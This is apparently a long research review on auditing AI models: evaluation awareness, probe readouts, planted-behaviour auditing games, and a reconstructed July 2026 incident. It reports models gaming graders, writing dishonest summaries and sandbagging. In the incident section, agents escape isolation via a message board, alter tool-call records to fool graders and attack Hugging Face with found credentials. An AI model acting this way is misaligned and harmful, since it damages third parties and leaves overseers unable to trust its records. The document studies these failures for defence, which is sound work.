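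Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, reports figures for the next generation from the card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. In coding environments where the risk of gaming the grader was high, about 24% of training episodes showed hidden awareness of being graded, and 6% were actively exploitative. The model hardly ever mentioned the grader. According to the blog, this awareness affected how the model presented its work, for example through hedging, phrases like "as you asked" and displays of openness, but didn't affect the code.

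In such an episode, the code looks like ordinary work and the visible reasoning doesn't mention a grader, but the readout suggests that the model wrote its report partly to please one. An auditor doesn't have to choose between these sources, because they are useful for different questions. If she wants to know whether the program works, she should run it and can ignore the readout. But if she was going to rely on the report because it sounded open about its faults, the readout gives her a reason to check each statement about them against the files.

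The same problem affects tests of honesty. Digital Applied reports that when Anthropic asked models to summarise coding sessions with failing tests and missing features, Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries 65.2% of the time and Mythos 5 only 6.0%. But a model that recognises the test could score this well and still be less honest in ordinary work. Repeating the test with evaluation awareness suppressed is one way to find out how much of the improvement remains.

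### Stated suspicion in tests and in real use

Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI compared a test of whether agents respect warnings with similar situations from real work, though they looked only at text. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* covers six models on long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle.

Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), an Argentine news report on the study, gives the percentages. Depending on the model, the visible reasoning mentioned a suspected test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test attempts. In the real cases, which came from anonymised records of OpenAI's coding tool Codex, it did so in 4.6% to 23.5%. These cases were chosen to resemble the test, so the rates don't apply to Codex in general. They do show that models can suspect a test during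 real work, so an auditor who reads "this is probably a test" in a transcript can't conclude that it was one.

Exame stresses that the figures measure only suspicion that a model put into words. If OpenAI's models resemble Mythos Preview, they may have been suspicious in many more attempts without writing it down, but nobody can work out how many from the Claude figures. The true difference in suspicion between tests and real use could be smaller or larger than the difference in what the models wrote.

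All six models did worse in the test than in comparable real cases, with success rates 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower. Hsu and Arnesen found that the models' guesses about what the test measured could explain much of this gap. Infobae reports a success rate of 61.3% when the model correctly guessed that it should respect warnings, and 22.8% when it thought the test was about resisting prompt injection. The overall rate was 46.1%.

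Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that an agent reads, so that the agent obeys them instead of its user. Suppose an agent finds a note in a folder telling it not to run a script on the live server. The agent stops if it thinks someone is testing whether it respects warnings, but if it thinks the note is an injected instruction, it may decide that it should ignore the note and run the script.

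Those percentages show only a correlation, and a clearer warning might make a model both more likely to guess the purpose and more likely to obey. So the researchers also changed what they told the models. Telling them only that this was an evaluation made no significant difference. Naming the correct purpose raised the success rate substantially, and naming a wrong one lowered it. This is good evidence that a model's assumption about the purpose affects its behaviour. How much of the gap this explains is less certain, because the test cases only approximately matched the real ones and there were just six models.

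The test still had some value. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published a month later, notes that models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use. An auditor could use such a test to choose the safer of two models, but shouldn't read the score as the rate at which either one will ignore warnings in real use.

More realistic tests can reduce the problem. OpenAI has tried replaying real conversations with a new model before release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that models suspect a test about as often in these replays as in real use. For agents, though, another model has to simulate the tools' replies, and OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in them can still reveal the test.

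### Why awareness can push a score either way

*Tracing Eval Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* cites other work, by the company Goodfire and AISI, that found the effect people usually fear. In that work, newer open-weight models mentioned more often that they were being tested, and this made them look safer than they were.

An informal experiment with Claude Fable 5.2 points the same way. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task with a tempting shortcut and added one sentence at the top saying that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. The share of runs in which the model took the shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the results, which come from a couple of days' work on one environment, very tentative.

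This seems to contradict OpenAI's finding that announcing an evaluation makes no difference, but peralice's sentence also hinted at the evaluation's purpose. A model that learns its behaviour is being measured can easily guess that it shouldn't cheat, but it may not know what counts as success if it learns only that it is being tested. Both results fit the view that awareness improves a score when the model guesses the purpose correctly and can lower it when the model guesses wrong. That view still needs a proper test, because the results come from different models and tasks.

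An internal readout for "this is a test" could be equally strong in a model about to respect a warning and in one about to ignore it as a prompt injection. To predict which way the belief would bias the model's behavior, an auditor would also need to know what the model thought the test was for. At present, the model's visible reasoning may be the better source for that, at least in runs where it mentions the purpose.

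peralice's other observations show why the text can't be the only source. Fable 5.2 had seemed remarkably honest across the wider set of tests, with almost no cheating in most environments. When the grader did mark runs as cheating, peralice at first suspected a bug in the grader, because the model's own description of its solutions sounded fine. In fact, the code used different numbers from the ones the model claimed, and the difference was material. The code settled what the model had done.

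Mowshowitz notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. So the same model was the most evaluation-aware of Anthropic's recent models, according to the company's internal readouts, and cheated much less when peralice mentioned a benchmark. These findings support each other, but they come from different runs, and neither shows what the model was representing when it gave the wrong numbers.

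### What a feature's name leaves open

An auditor should be as sceptical of a readout as of the text the model writes. Devbunova's probe for evaluation awareness had mostly learned to recognise the layout of benchmark questions, and readouts in Claude audits could mislead in similar ways. In an automated audit, software usually writes the messages that a human would write in real use. A direction that separates audits from real use could therefore be tracking machine-written text. The model might treat such text as a clue that it's in a test, or it might not use it at all.

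Anthropic states that Sonnet 5's internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use. This shows that the information is available inside the model, but researchers need steering or some other intervention to show that the model acts on it. A network holds a great deal of information about any text it reads, including its language and probably its length, and most of it has little effect on a given decision.

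A feature may also track a topic rather than the intention the auditor wants to know about. In its card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to serve a user's goals, and concludes from interpretability work that the model is aware that these actions are transgressive while it takes them. This may well be true, but an active feature for rule-breaking wouldn't be enough to show it. In the invented test-repair run, such a feature could be strong because the agent knew that it shouldn't edit the test, because it had considered whether the edit was allowed and decided that it was, or because it had just read a file of company rules.

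As a simple check, an auditor could collect texts that share the topic but not the intention, such as runs in which an agent discusses the rules on editing tests and then follows them. If the feature is just as strong in those runs, she can't use it to infer what the test-repair agent intended.

### Why readouts are still worth having

The best argument for readouts is that a model has less control over them than over its visible reasoning. A model can keep a suspicion out of its visible reasoning by not writing it down, but if the suspicion affects what the model does, it must be represented somewhere in the activations. Training also acts directly on the text, so penalising a model for writing about graders may stop it from mentioning them without making it think about them any less. OpenAI, in work with Apollo Research, warns that reasoning about graders may not stay legible in what models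 write.

A probe can still miss a model's suspicion that it is being evaluated, because the activations might carry that suspicion in a form the probe doesn't detect. And if a developer trains the model to keep the probe's reading low, the model can learn to lower the reading without losing the suspicion, which would make the readout unreliable in the same way as the visible reasoning. A readout is therefore more trustworthy if it wasn't used in training.

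Outsiders also can't take their own readings, because Anthropic doesn't publish the parameters of its Claude models. They have to rely on the company's choice of layer, examples and threshold, and on its decision about which results to publish. cheema could point out that the Mythos 5.2 card lacked an estimate of the effect on behaviour, but couldn't supply one.

Deception detectors are also hard to evaluate, because measuring their accuracy requires examples of known deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't have enough examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. A false statement counts as deception only if the model also represented the truth and meant to mislead. By that standard, neither o3's story about the prime number nor Mythos 5's talk of a simulated internet would be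 a safe training example.

Telling a model to lie is an easy way to get clearly labelled examples, but a model that lies on instruction is doing what its user wants. A probe trained on these examples could learn to detect role-play, or the instruction itself, and score perfectly on them while missing lies that nobody asked the model to tell. The deception probe in the test-repair run may have this weakness. Researchers can get closer to a fair test by training a hidden behaviour into a model, so that they know the right answer before the auditors begin.

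## Models with planted behaviours: what each source reveals when the answer is known

An auditor who reports that a model has a hidden goal usually can't find out whether she was right. No log records a model's goals, and the model's own statements are part of the evidence in dispute. Missed goals are even harder to notice, because the auditor finds nothing whether she missed a goal or there was none. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an audit that looked for hidden goals, among other things, in Claude Opus 4 before its release. Nobody knew beforehand what that audit should find, so it couldn't directly show how often its methods miss a goal or raise a false alarm.

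Researchers measure such errors by training a chosen behaviour into a model, then giving this "model organism" to auditors who don't know what the behaviour is. Because the researchers planted the behaviour, they can mark the auditors' findings as right or wrong. But the answer key covers only the planted behaviour. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) point out in *AuditBench* that the original model may already have had unwanted behaviours, and that an auditor who reports one of those has found a real problem but is marked wrong.

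### Four teams and one hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test of this type in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They gave a model the hidden objective of getting high scores from its reward model, the program that scores its answers during training. Four teams investigated the model without knowing about the objective, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of them found it. Although the teams used several techniques, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, credit the discovery to inspecting features in the model's activations.

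An objective like this is hard to recognise from the model's answers, because an answer that the reward model scores highly usually helps the user too. The exceptions occur only where the reward model has a flaw, and an auditor doesn't know in advance where the flaws are.

Three of the four teams found the hidden objective, which shows that auditors can find one but gives little evidence of how often they will. A 95% interval for the success rate runs from 19% to 99%, and it applies only to this objective, since all four teams examined the same model. The teams can't repeat the audit because they now know the answer.

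Anthropic therefore replaced the people with an automated investigator, which can start afresh each time. It solved the same game 13% of the time in single runs, and 42% of the time when Anthropic pooled the findings of many runs. If the runs were independent, just four would have a 43% chance of at least one success. Pooling many runs therefore helped less than expected, perhaps because the runs tended to make the same mistakes, or because the investigator didn't choose the right answer when it was among the findings.

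### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test, with 56 models. They planted each of 14 behaviours in four versions of the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations. Others, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only when the subject comes up. In one behaviour, a model that can't solve a programming problem writes the expected test results into its code and presents this as a complete solution. The invented test-repair agent may have done something similar.

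The four versions of a behaviour differ in whether the model learned it from example conversations or from documents describing it, and in how strongly the researchers trained the model not to admit to it. The auditor was an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it had one extra tool. In each set-up it examined every model 16 times, for a total of 896 runs, and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

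Three of the tools make the model write something other than a normal reply. One has it continue a raw text, another has it predict what the user will say next, and the third has it finish an answer that the auditor has begun. Each tool also had an assisted version, in which a second model wrote many varied prompts for the auditor.

| Extra tool | Share of runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
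| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| The three prompting tools, unassisted | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| The three prompting tools, assisted | 51.6% to 58.0% |
| Summaries of 50 earlier test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the model toward honesty | 22.3% |

The assisted tools use only what the model writes, and they beat every tool that used its activations. The five activation-based tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations and had the same weaker training, and they lowered the rate by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points on models with the stronger training.

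Results differed widely between behaviours, which the averages do not show. One document-trained model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when it discussed specific legislation. The auditor found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 when it could also see which features were active, because features for AI governance and criticism of government prompted it to ask about policy. With assisted text completion, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs. Another behaviour was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, and none of the activation-based tools helped to find it. But when the auditor had the model predict its users' messages, the model wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The auditor then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and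 14 of 16 on another.

### Good evidence that didn't help the auditor

While developing the tools, Sheshadri and colleagues checked whether each tool's output contained useful information about the hidden behaviour. Some tools passed this check but still didn't help the auditor. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap.

In two thirds of the runs that offered unassisted text completion, the auditor never tried it. In other runs, having a tool led the auditor to neglect a method that worked. With summaries of earlier conversations, it questioned the model only about a third as often as without them, and in half of these runs it used questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. On models that withhold information when users might harm animals, the auditor succeeded in 60 of 64 runs with chat alone, but in only 37 with the summaries. The summaries did help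 on models that defer to users who are wrong, where successes rose from 17 to 41 out of 64.

Steering models toward honesty often made them confess to faults they didn't have. The auditor noticed that the steered and unsteered answers differed and investigated the false confessions. An auditor who relied on steering in a real case might well report such confessions as findings.

The auditor also failed to draw the right conclusion from evidence it had read. For the model that writes expected results into its code, the active features included one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was a good hint, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and coding. Another model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The summaries described this behaviour, but the auditor reported flattery.

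Claude Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's smaller models, and Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve. But in AISI's test with GPT-6.2 Astra, a far stronger reviewer missed more violations once it could read the reasoning, which suggests that better models won't automatically close the gap. To find out whether a tool helps, researchers have to test it with the auditor who will use it.

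AuditBench can't measure false alarms, because all 56 models had a planted behaviour and the auditor could get nine guesses out of ten wrong without penalty. In a real audit, a report with one correct accusation and nine false ones would be close to useless.

### Deliberate underperformance and three false alarms

An earlier AISI exam included harmless models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied sandbagging, where models conceal their abilities in tests. A red team prepared five models. Two underperformed on at least one test, and the red team could switch off the underperformance to prove that the ability was there. The other three did as well as they could, although the red team was allowed to give any of the five odd but harmless habits.

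A blue team of three or four people had to work out which models were underperforming. It could compare each one with a smaller model that it knew to be honest. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use deception probes. In the second, it had another 80 hours and could also train the models further. It got no feedback on its results between the phases.

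| Model | Truth | Blue team's belief in sandbagging, phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed on one set of hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase the blue team classified only Oak correctly. It wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but Cedar underperformed the most widely. In the second phase the team classified Cedar and Maple correctly but changed its answer on Oak and got it wrong. Coin flips would get two or three models right on average. The team's percentages probably exaggerate what it believed, since it could win only by giving at least 90% to every guilty model and at most 50% to every harmless one.

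The most instructive false alarm was Yew, a copy of the team's small honest comparison model, padded to look larger. The team became suspicious when Yew repeated commands that had already failed, because they expected more from a model of that apparent size. An automated transcript reader made a similar mistake with Baobab, which shows how a reviewer who expects sandbagging can explain almost any score. Baobab had scored 49.9% on a set of difficult science questions, and the honest comparison model only 30%, but the reader argued that a score so close to half might be a deliberate attempt to look neither weak nor strong.

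Changing the prompts, which included trying Bible verses, didn't work much better. Honest models often improved as much as models hiding their ability, although the team had expected the right instructions to improve the latter more. Each honest model also responded to different prompts. The team correctly suspected Oak because it improved by 8 percentage points, but the same method also cast suspicion on harmless models.

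The probes gave the best evidence in the first phase. Cedar's readings were high across many tests, more consistently than any other model's. The team saw this but, with some reason, didn't trust the probes enough to act on it. The probes also responded to double negatives, a harmless habit that the red team had given to Baobab and Oak. Maple's readings looked high because the team had compared them with too small a set of ordinary conversations, and the effect disappeared when researchers later used a larger set. When the team told Oak to underperform, the probe's reading didn't rise, so the team rightly ignored that probe.

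Further training produced the clearest signal. The team trained a model on one correct solution to a task and measured how much its score rose. Cedar's scores rose sharply on several tests. But honest models can also improve from an example. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, so the team kept accusing it, and the honest comparison model gained 10 points on a different test. The team ran out of time before it could train Yew, or train any model on the hacking exercises. Researchers later found that one example would have raised Oak's score on those exercises by about 35 points. That would probably have exposed Oak, but it would also have exaggerated how much Oak was underperforming, because switching off the underperformance raised its score by only 13 points.

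Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing underperformance may be easier than detecting it. An evaluator who only wants to know how dangerous a model could be can train every model on correct examples and use the higher score, without finding out why the first score was low. This doesn't help someone who has to determine whether the model or its developer was hiding something.

In a practice game with simpler models, the blue team had identified one of the two models with planted behaviours in 40 hours and wrongly flagged none of the three harmless ones, though the red team had made little effort to fool it. The study used ten models in total and one blue team, so Taylor and colleagues don't claim to have measured an error rate for any method.

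### Models that explain themselves falsely

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) used 720 small models to test whether internal readouts help more when a model's explanation is missing or wrong. Each model had learned a rule for making a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to buy a car, given ten facts about the case. A third of the models had also learned to explain their rule correctly, a third had learned no explanation, and a third had learned a false one that cited only irrelevant facts. The auditor, based on two OpenAI models, saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict 90 others.

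When the explanations were true, asking for them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they were missing or false, the best internal tools, which estimate how strongly each fact in the prompt affects the decision, raised prediction accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Tools that list active features or translate activations into likely words gave no reliable benefit. Their output seemed to depend mostly on which facts were in the prompt, whether or not the model had used them.

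Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any readout can add. If *I* is the information the readout gives about the model's next decision, beyond what the auditor already knows from the examples and the explanation, the best possible accuracy can rise by at most √(*I*/2). A readout that only repeats a true explanation has an *I* of zero and can't help. A gain of 5 points requires an *I* of at least 0.005. For comparison, learning the result of a fair coin toss gives 0.69. The limit doesn't guarantee any gain, since an auditor may fail to use the information.

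### From planted to natural behaviour

Planted behaviours are probably easier to find than natural ones. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared 33 models with their versions from before the planting. The average difference in activations over the first few tokens of unrelated web text was often enough to reveal the subject of the training. For a model with false beliefs about baking, it pointed to words such as "culinary". An automated auditor with this information was more than twice as successful as one that could only chat with the models at naming the general purpose of the training, and over 30 times as successful at identifying specific details. A behaviour that develops gradually during ordinary training may leave no such concentrated trace, and an auditor may not have an earlier version of the model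 for comparison.

Auditors in these exams also know that there is something to find. In AuditBench, the agent could keep guessing because a hidden behaviour certainly existed. Knowing this makes success easier, but in a real audit the same expectation would produce accusations like the one against Yew.

Planting can also make a behaviour harder to find. AISI's red team designed its models to mislead auditors, which Taylor and colleagues compare to what a malicious developer might do. The team also trained the models directly to underperform, so they never had to reason about whether to do it. A model that developed the behaviour by itself might have to reason about it visibly, where a reader could notice. But Taylor and colleagues warn that further training may expose planted underperformance more easily than the natural kind, because a model with its own reasons for hiding an ability might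 resist the training. The study's results could therefore understate how well reading a model's reasoning works and overstate how well further training works.

Zhong and colleagues defend their simple models by arguing that a tool that struggles under favourable conditions is unlikely to succeed in a real audit. That argument holds only if planted models are easier in every way that matters to the tool. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) give a reason to doubt this in *How to train your model organism*, where they found that the planting had damaged the *Pando* models they examined. The quality of these models' conversation averaged 86% of the original model's, and their written reasoning had become easy to distinguish from the original's. Wang and colleagues then taught 80 models the same rules with a gentler method. Where this restored more general ability, the accuracy of the tool that translates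 activations into words tended to improve more. Some of that tool's apparent failure may therefore be due to damaged models.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this is only a correlation, and it doesn't always have the same sign. They also audited 163 models that answer medical questions, in which they had planted biases about patients' sex, age or race. Racial bias showed more in the activations of models that had kept more medical knowledge, but sex bias showed less in those of models that had kept more conversational ability. How often a model's written reasoning mentioned its bias was a much better guide to whether an auditor could find the bias by prompting alone (a correlation of 0.79).

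Szablewski and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that the way a behaviour is planted affects how often an auditor identifies it. They trained the same three harmless behaviours into models by seven methods, adjusting the training so that each behaviour appeared about equally often whatever the method. An auditor using a readout that describes activations in words identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time in directly trained models, 16.3% in models that had learned it from another planted model's answers, and 10.8% in models where it was worked into ordinary training. This last method is probably closer to how a natural behaviour develops. Retraining one behaviour with the data in a different order changed the results little, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The models have only about a billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

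Adding unrelated material to the training data doesn't reliably solve the problem. Minder and colleagues found that it mostly removed the telltale traces, but in eight comparisons by Szablewski and colleagues, it made the behaviour substantially harder to read in two, easier in two, and left it about the same in four. The ranking of the training methods also changed between behaviours and between base models, so researchers can't correct for the method with a fixed adjustment.

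AuditBench finds the same dependence in a larger model. Averaged over the tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest of the four versions and 22.2% on the hardest. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which version is closest to a future model with a natural fault, and recommend testing tools on many kinds of planting. That protects against choosing a tool that works on only one kind, but behaviours planted in all these ways could still differ from natural behaviour in the same way.

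Specific failures are more likely to carry over than success rates. A probe that responds to double negatives in Baobab could do so in any model that uses them. But a 58% success rate on AuditBench doesn't mean that an auditor would find 58% of natural faults, and none of these studies tested this. A direct test would need a natural behaviour whose cause researchers had already established by other means. GPT-6 Astra's poor work on safety research might be a candidate, since OpenAI used matched tasks to show that the description of the work affected the result. Researchers could give that model to auditors who hadn't heard of the finding, plant a similar behaviour in another model, and compare how often the auditors found each.

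## Reconstructing the Hugging Face incident from incomplete and altered records

Nobody planted the behaviour that led OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face in July 2026, so the investigators had no known answer to check their findings against. The transcripts also had gaps, and some of the agents had altered the record of their own tool calls.

The company Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. In the week of July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a hidden piece of data, the flag, as proof. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but some found they could leave messages for each other in an internal software store they all used. Between July 8 and July 13, about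 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this message board, many of them about ways to cheat. On July 10, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet. By the afternoon of July 11, about 700 agents were attacking the company's servers, mainly hoping to learn how OpenAI's grader worked, and they reached private databases and code. Many of the agents stopped running early on July 12, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13.

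This account comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and published their findings on August 26. OpenAI published its own report the same day. The three investigators hadn't seen that report beforehand and didn't try to confirm it.

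### What the investigators had to work with

The investigators used two main records. One was a copy of the message board with 1.2 million entries. Most entries were fragments of files, because agents had to split a file into hundreds or thousands of pieces to post it. The investigators identified about 6,000 files and 63,000 ordinary messages. The other was a set of about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long.

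The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, that a switch to a fresh copy of the software store on July 6 had erased an earlier message board, and that no critical steps were missing from the days before the switch. The investigators saw no sign of redaction in the transcripts, but they couldn't check the other two statements in the same way because they couldn't search OpenAI's systems.

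About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI deactivated after the incident. The investigators therefore couldn't test what the agents would have done in other conditions by restarting runs with altered evidence, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos 5.

The two records were most useful together. Anyone on the board could post under any name, and on July 13 one agent admitted it had accidentally impersonated another. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically, but by the end of that day only 19 had done so, and they had signed a total of 429 messages. For nearly all the other messages, the best evidence of who wrote one is a transcript containing the call that posted it.

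### Tracing messages back to transcripts

The investigators also used that link to measure how much of the activity the transcripts covered. They drew messages at random from the board, leaving out file fragments, and had AI agents search the transcripts for the call that had posted each message. If the transcripts contain most of the activity, most of the messages should be traceable.

| Transcripts searched | Searched by | Messages | Result |
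|---|---|---|---|
| About 285 | The investigators | 15 about the attack, from a sample of 100 | 3 traced (20%) |
| The same | OpenAI, in more detail | The same 15 | 6 traced (40%) |
| The same | OpenAI | About 300 clearly about the attack, from a sample of 2,000 | 25% traced |
| About 1,300 | The investigators | 100 on any subject | 93 traced to an exact call, 6 more to an agent |

The first result is very imprecise, with a 95% interval from 4% to 48%. OpenAI's larger sample narrows this to roughly 20% to 30%. OpenAI estimated the true share at about 30%, because its search would have missed some calls.

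The two searches used the same 15 messages and the same transcripts, so the difference between three and six came entirely from how thoroughly each party looked. An untraced message may have come from an agent outside the set, or the search may have missed it. If the matches are correct, the traced share is therefore a minimum for coverage.

Coverage this low makes it hard to conclude that something didn't happen. If an event seemed 50% likely beforehand and transcripts with 25% coverage show no sign of it, there is still a 43% chance that it happened, by the same calculation as for a missing tool call. With 93% coverage, the chance is about 7%.

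The published figures for the final test differ by one message, which doesn't affect the conclusion. According to the text, the search found the exact call for 93 of the 100 messages and the likely author of six more, leaving one untraced. But the accompanying table lists seven messages traced only to an agent, which brings the total to 101. The investigators may have counted one message posted by a script in two rows. One row covers three messages posted after their authors' transcripts ended, and according to a footnote, a script left running posted one of them. Another row contains a single message posted by a script.

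Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the board's activity during these days, and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of it. Of 100 messages, 99 were traced to an agent. The 95% confidence interval for that share starts just under 95%, so "well over" is slightly too confident. An exact call was found for 93 of the 100, which gives an interval from 86% to 97%.

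The two figures differ because an agent can be in the set while part of its transcript is missing. Resetting an agent's container, the closed-off environment it worked in, erased the recent part of its transcript and returned the agent to an earlier state, but any messages it had posted stayed on the board. Two of the 100 sampled messages came from one such agent, which later noted in its reasoning that it had found messages of its own that it didn't remember sending.

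A separate calculation suggests that resets destroyed 3% to 4% of the agents' activity after they found the board. The first result was 7.5%, but the investigators thought this was too high and lowered it. OpenAI redacted their reasons, so readers can't check the adjustment.

The test also measures coverage of the message board only. OpenAI had selected most of the transcripts because they mentioned the board, and the investigators drew their sample from the board. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board could therefore be missing from both records, and tracing would not reveal this. Agents exchanged some files through an outside service and Hugging Face datasets. OpenAI estimates that the main board holds at least 95% of the communication that passed through the software store. This estimate fits what the investigators saw, but they didn't check it carefully.

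### Working out when things happened

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no timestamps for individual actions, and OpenAI said it couldn't recover them in the time available. As a result, the investigators could see that two agents had made the same discovery but not which had made it first.

They looked for places where an agent had learned the time from its environment, for instance by running a command that prints the date, and estimated when the other actions happened by spacing them evenly between those readings. Suppose an agent read the time at 14:00 and again at 14:10, with 20 steps in between. The method puts the fifth step at 14:02:30. But if the first step was a nine-minute download, the fifth happened after 14:09.

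To test the method, the investigators hid a known time, estimated it from its neighbours and compared the estimate with the known time. Across about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The largest error was about nine hours, but the fifth largest was only about 20 minutes.

This test makes the method look better than it is. The investigators could hide a time only where they had one, and known times tend to come in clusters, so most of the hidden times had another known time close by. Errors are probably larger in long stretches without a clock reading and near the start or end of a run. The investigators therefore asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions. Their own times were right to within seconds for the ten actions where the agent had seen a clock, and to within a few minutes for the ten in between. This check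 is less biased, but ten estimates are too few to find rare mistakes. If 5% of all estimates were badly wrong, a sample of ten would contain none of them about 60% of the time.

The estimated times are accurate enough to show how the attack grew from hour to hour, but often not which agent acted first. At least three agents seem to have altered a tool record before the agent whose method others copied did, though the investigators acknowledge that their times could be wrong. They also found an apparent alteration from before the board existed, and concluded that the transcript was out of order, the estimated time was far off, or nobody had altered anything.

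Investigators also can't tell from accurate times alone why something happened. A large group of agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at about 01:30 on July 12. The investigators suspect that some outside process ended the runs, but they didn't examine how the agents' transcripts end.

### Tool records that the agents had altered

In the o3 and Replit cases, an auditor could check an agent's claims against what its tools could do or what the system contained. In the Hugging Face incident, the tool trace was sometimes false too. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, contain clear evidence that an agent had altered the record of a tool call. An altered record may show output that the command didn't produce, or a command that the agent didn't run. In one example, the command should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST".

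The agent's reasoning explains the mismatch, because the agent noted there with excitement that its test had worked. The visible reasoning therefore corrected the tool trace, whereas auditors usually expect to use the trace to correct the reasoning. The agents wrote openly about these alterations, and a search found no attempts to disguise their reasoning. The investigators don't know why the agents were so open. One possibility they suggest is that OpenAI tries not to train on chains of thought, so the agents may have learned not to worry about graders reading them.

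All the alterations they found were small, obvious tests. An agent also had to take visible steps to prepare an alteration, so the transcript usually contains signs that one was coming. Many agents wanted to go further and remove earlier parts of their transcripts. Some edited log files they could access, but this didn't change the transcripts, which OpenAI had recorded separately.

The investigators nearly missed the alterations. On their second visit, they used GPT-5.6 Sol to search the transcripts for deception aimed at humans, and it didn't flag any of the alterations. They found examples only while following up the results of that search, and then searched specifically for tampering. The earlier search may have missed the alterations because a false tool result meant for an automatic grader could easily fall outside the description of deception aimed at humans.

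The figure of 96 is a minimum, because even the specific search missed known cases, including one by the agent that had founded the message board. The AI reviewers had trouble following the alterations, which were complicated and happened partly in the background. Estimates of how many agents wanted to tamper with their transcripts vary even more, from at least 20% on a narrow reading to about 50% on a looser one.

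The investigators couldn't rule out subtler alterations, because a successful one might leave a transcript that looks normal. But they think it unlikely that they missed any ambitious ones. The agents' techniques improved step by step, so if the agents had progressed from crude tests to undetectable changes, the investigators would expect to find some cases in between, and they found none. They also saw no announcement of such a success on the board, though they didn't search thoroughly.

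This argument is good for techniques that the agents developed together, since they posted their progress for others to try, but weaker for a discovery that an agent kept to itself. A stronger check would compare the transcripts with records from machines that the agents couldn't reach. The message board provides a check on a small part of the trace, because some call must have posted each message on it. But it can't confirm the many calls that posted nothing.

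Agents could have changed the board before OpenAI copied it on July 20. OpenAI has said that by July 19 they had administrator rights on a cluster that ran the software store. In the transcripts, agents sometimes tried to delete or edit messages. The investigators never saw an attempt succeed, but they had no transcripts from after July 13. They consider a significant change unlikely, partly because the agents had little reason to make one.

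Tracing messages from the transcripts to the board could reveal deletions. Tracing them from the board to the transcripts can't, because a deleted message is no longer on the board to be sampled. The investigators built a database of messages from the transcripts for another purpose, and it contains about 110,000 that seem distinct, far more than the 70,000 or so messages and files on the board. They attribute the excess partly to duplicates but mostly to messages that agents tried and failed to post, for example because they were too long. That's plausible, but deletions would also produce an excess. An auditor could sample the messages missing from the board and check whether the software store returned an error for each.

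### A real motive and a false belief

The agents' effort makes little sense given how OpenAI graded them. Within hours of founding the board, they had worked out how to compute the correct flag for any task, and one agent confirmed the method against a real flag. As far as Wijk and colleagues understand, OpenAI's grader checked only the flag, so agents with impossible tasks could have passed by submitting the computed flag, without altering a transcript or attacking anyone.

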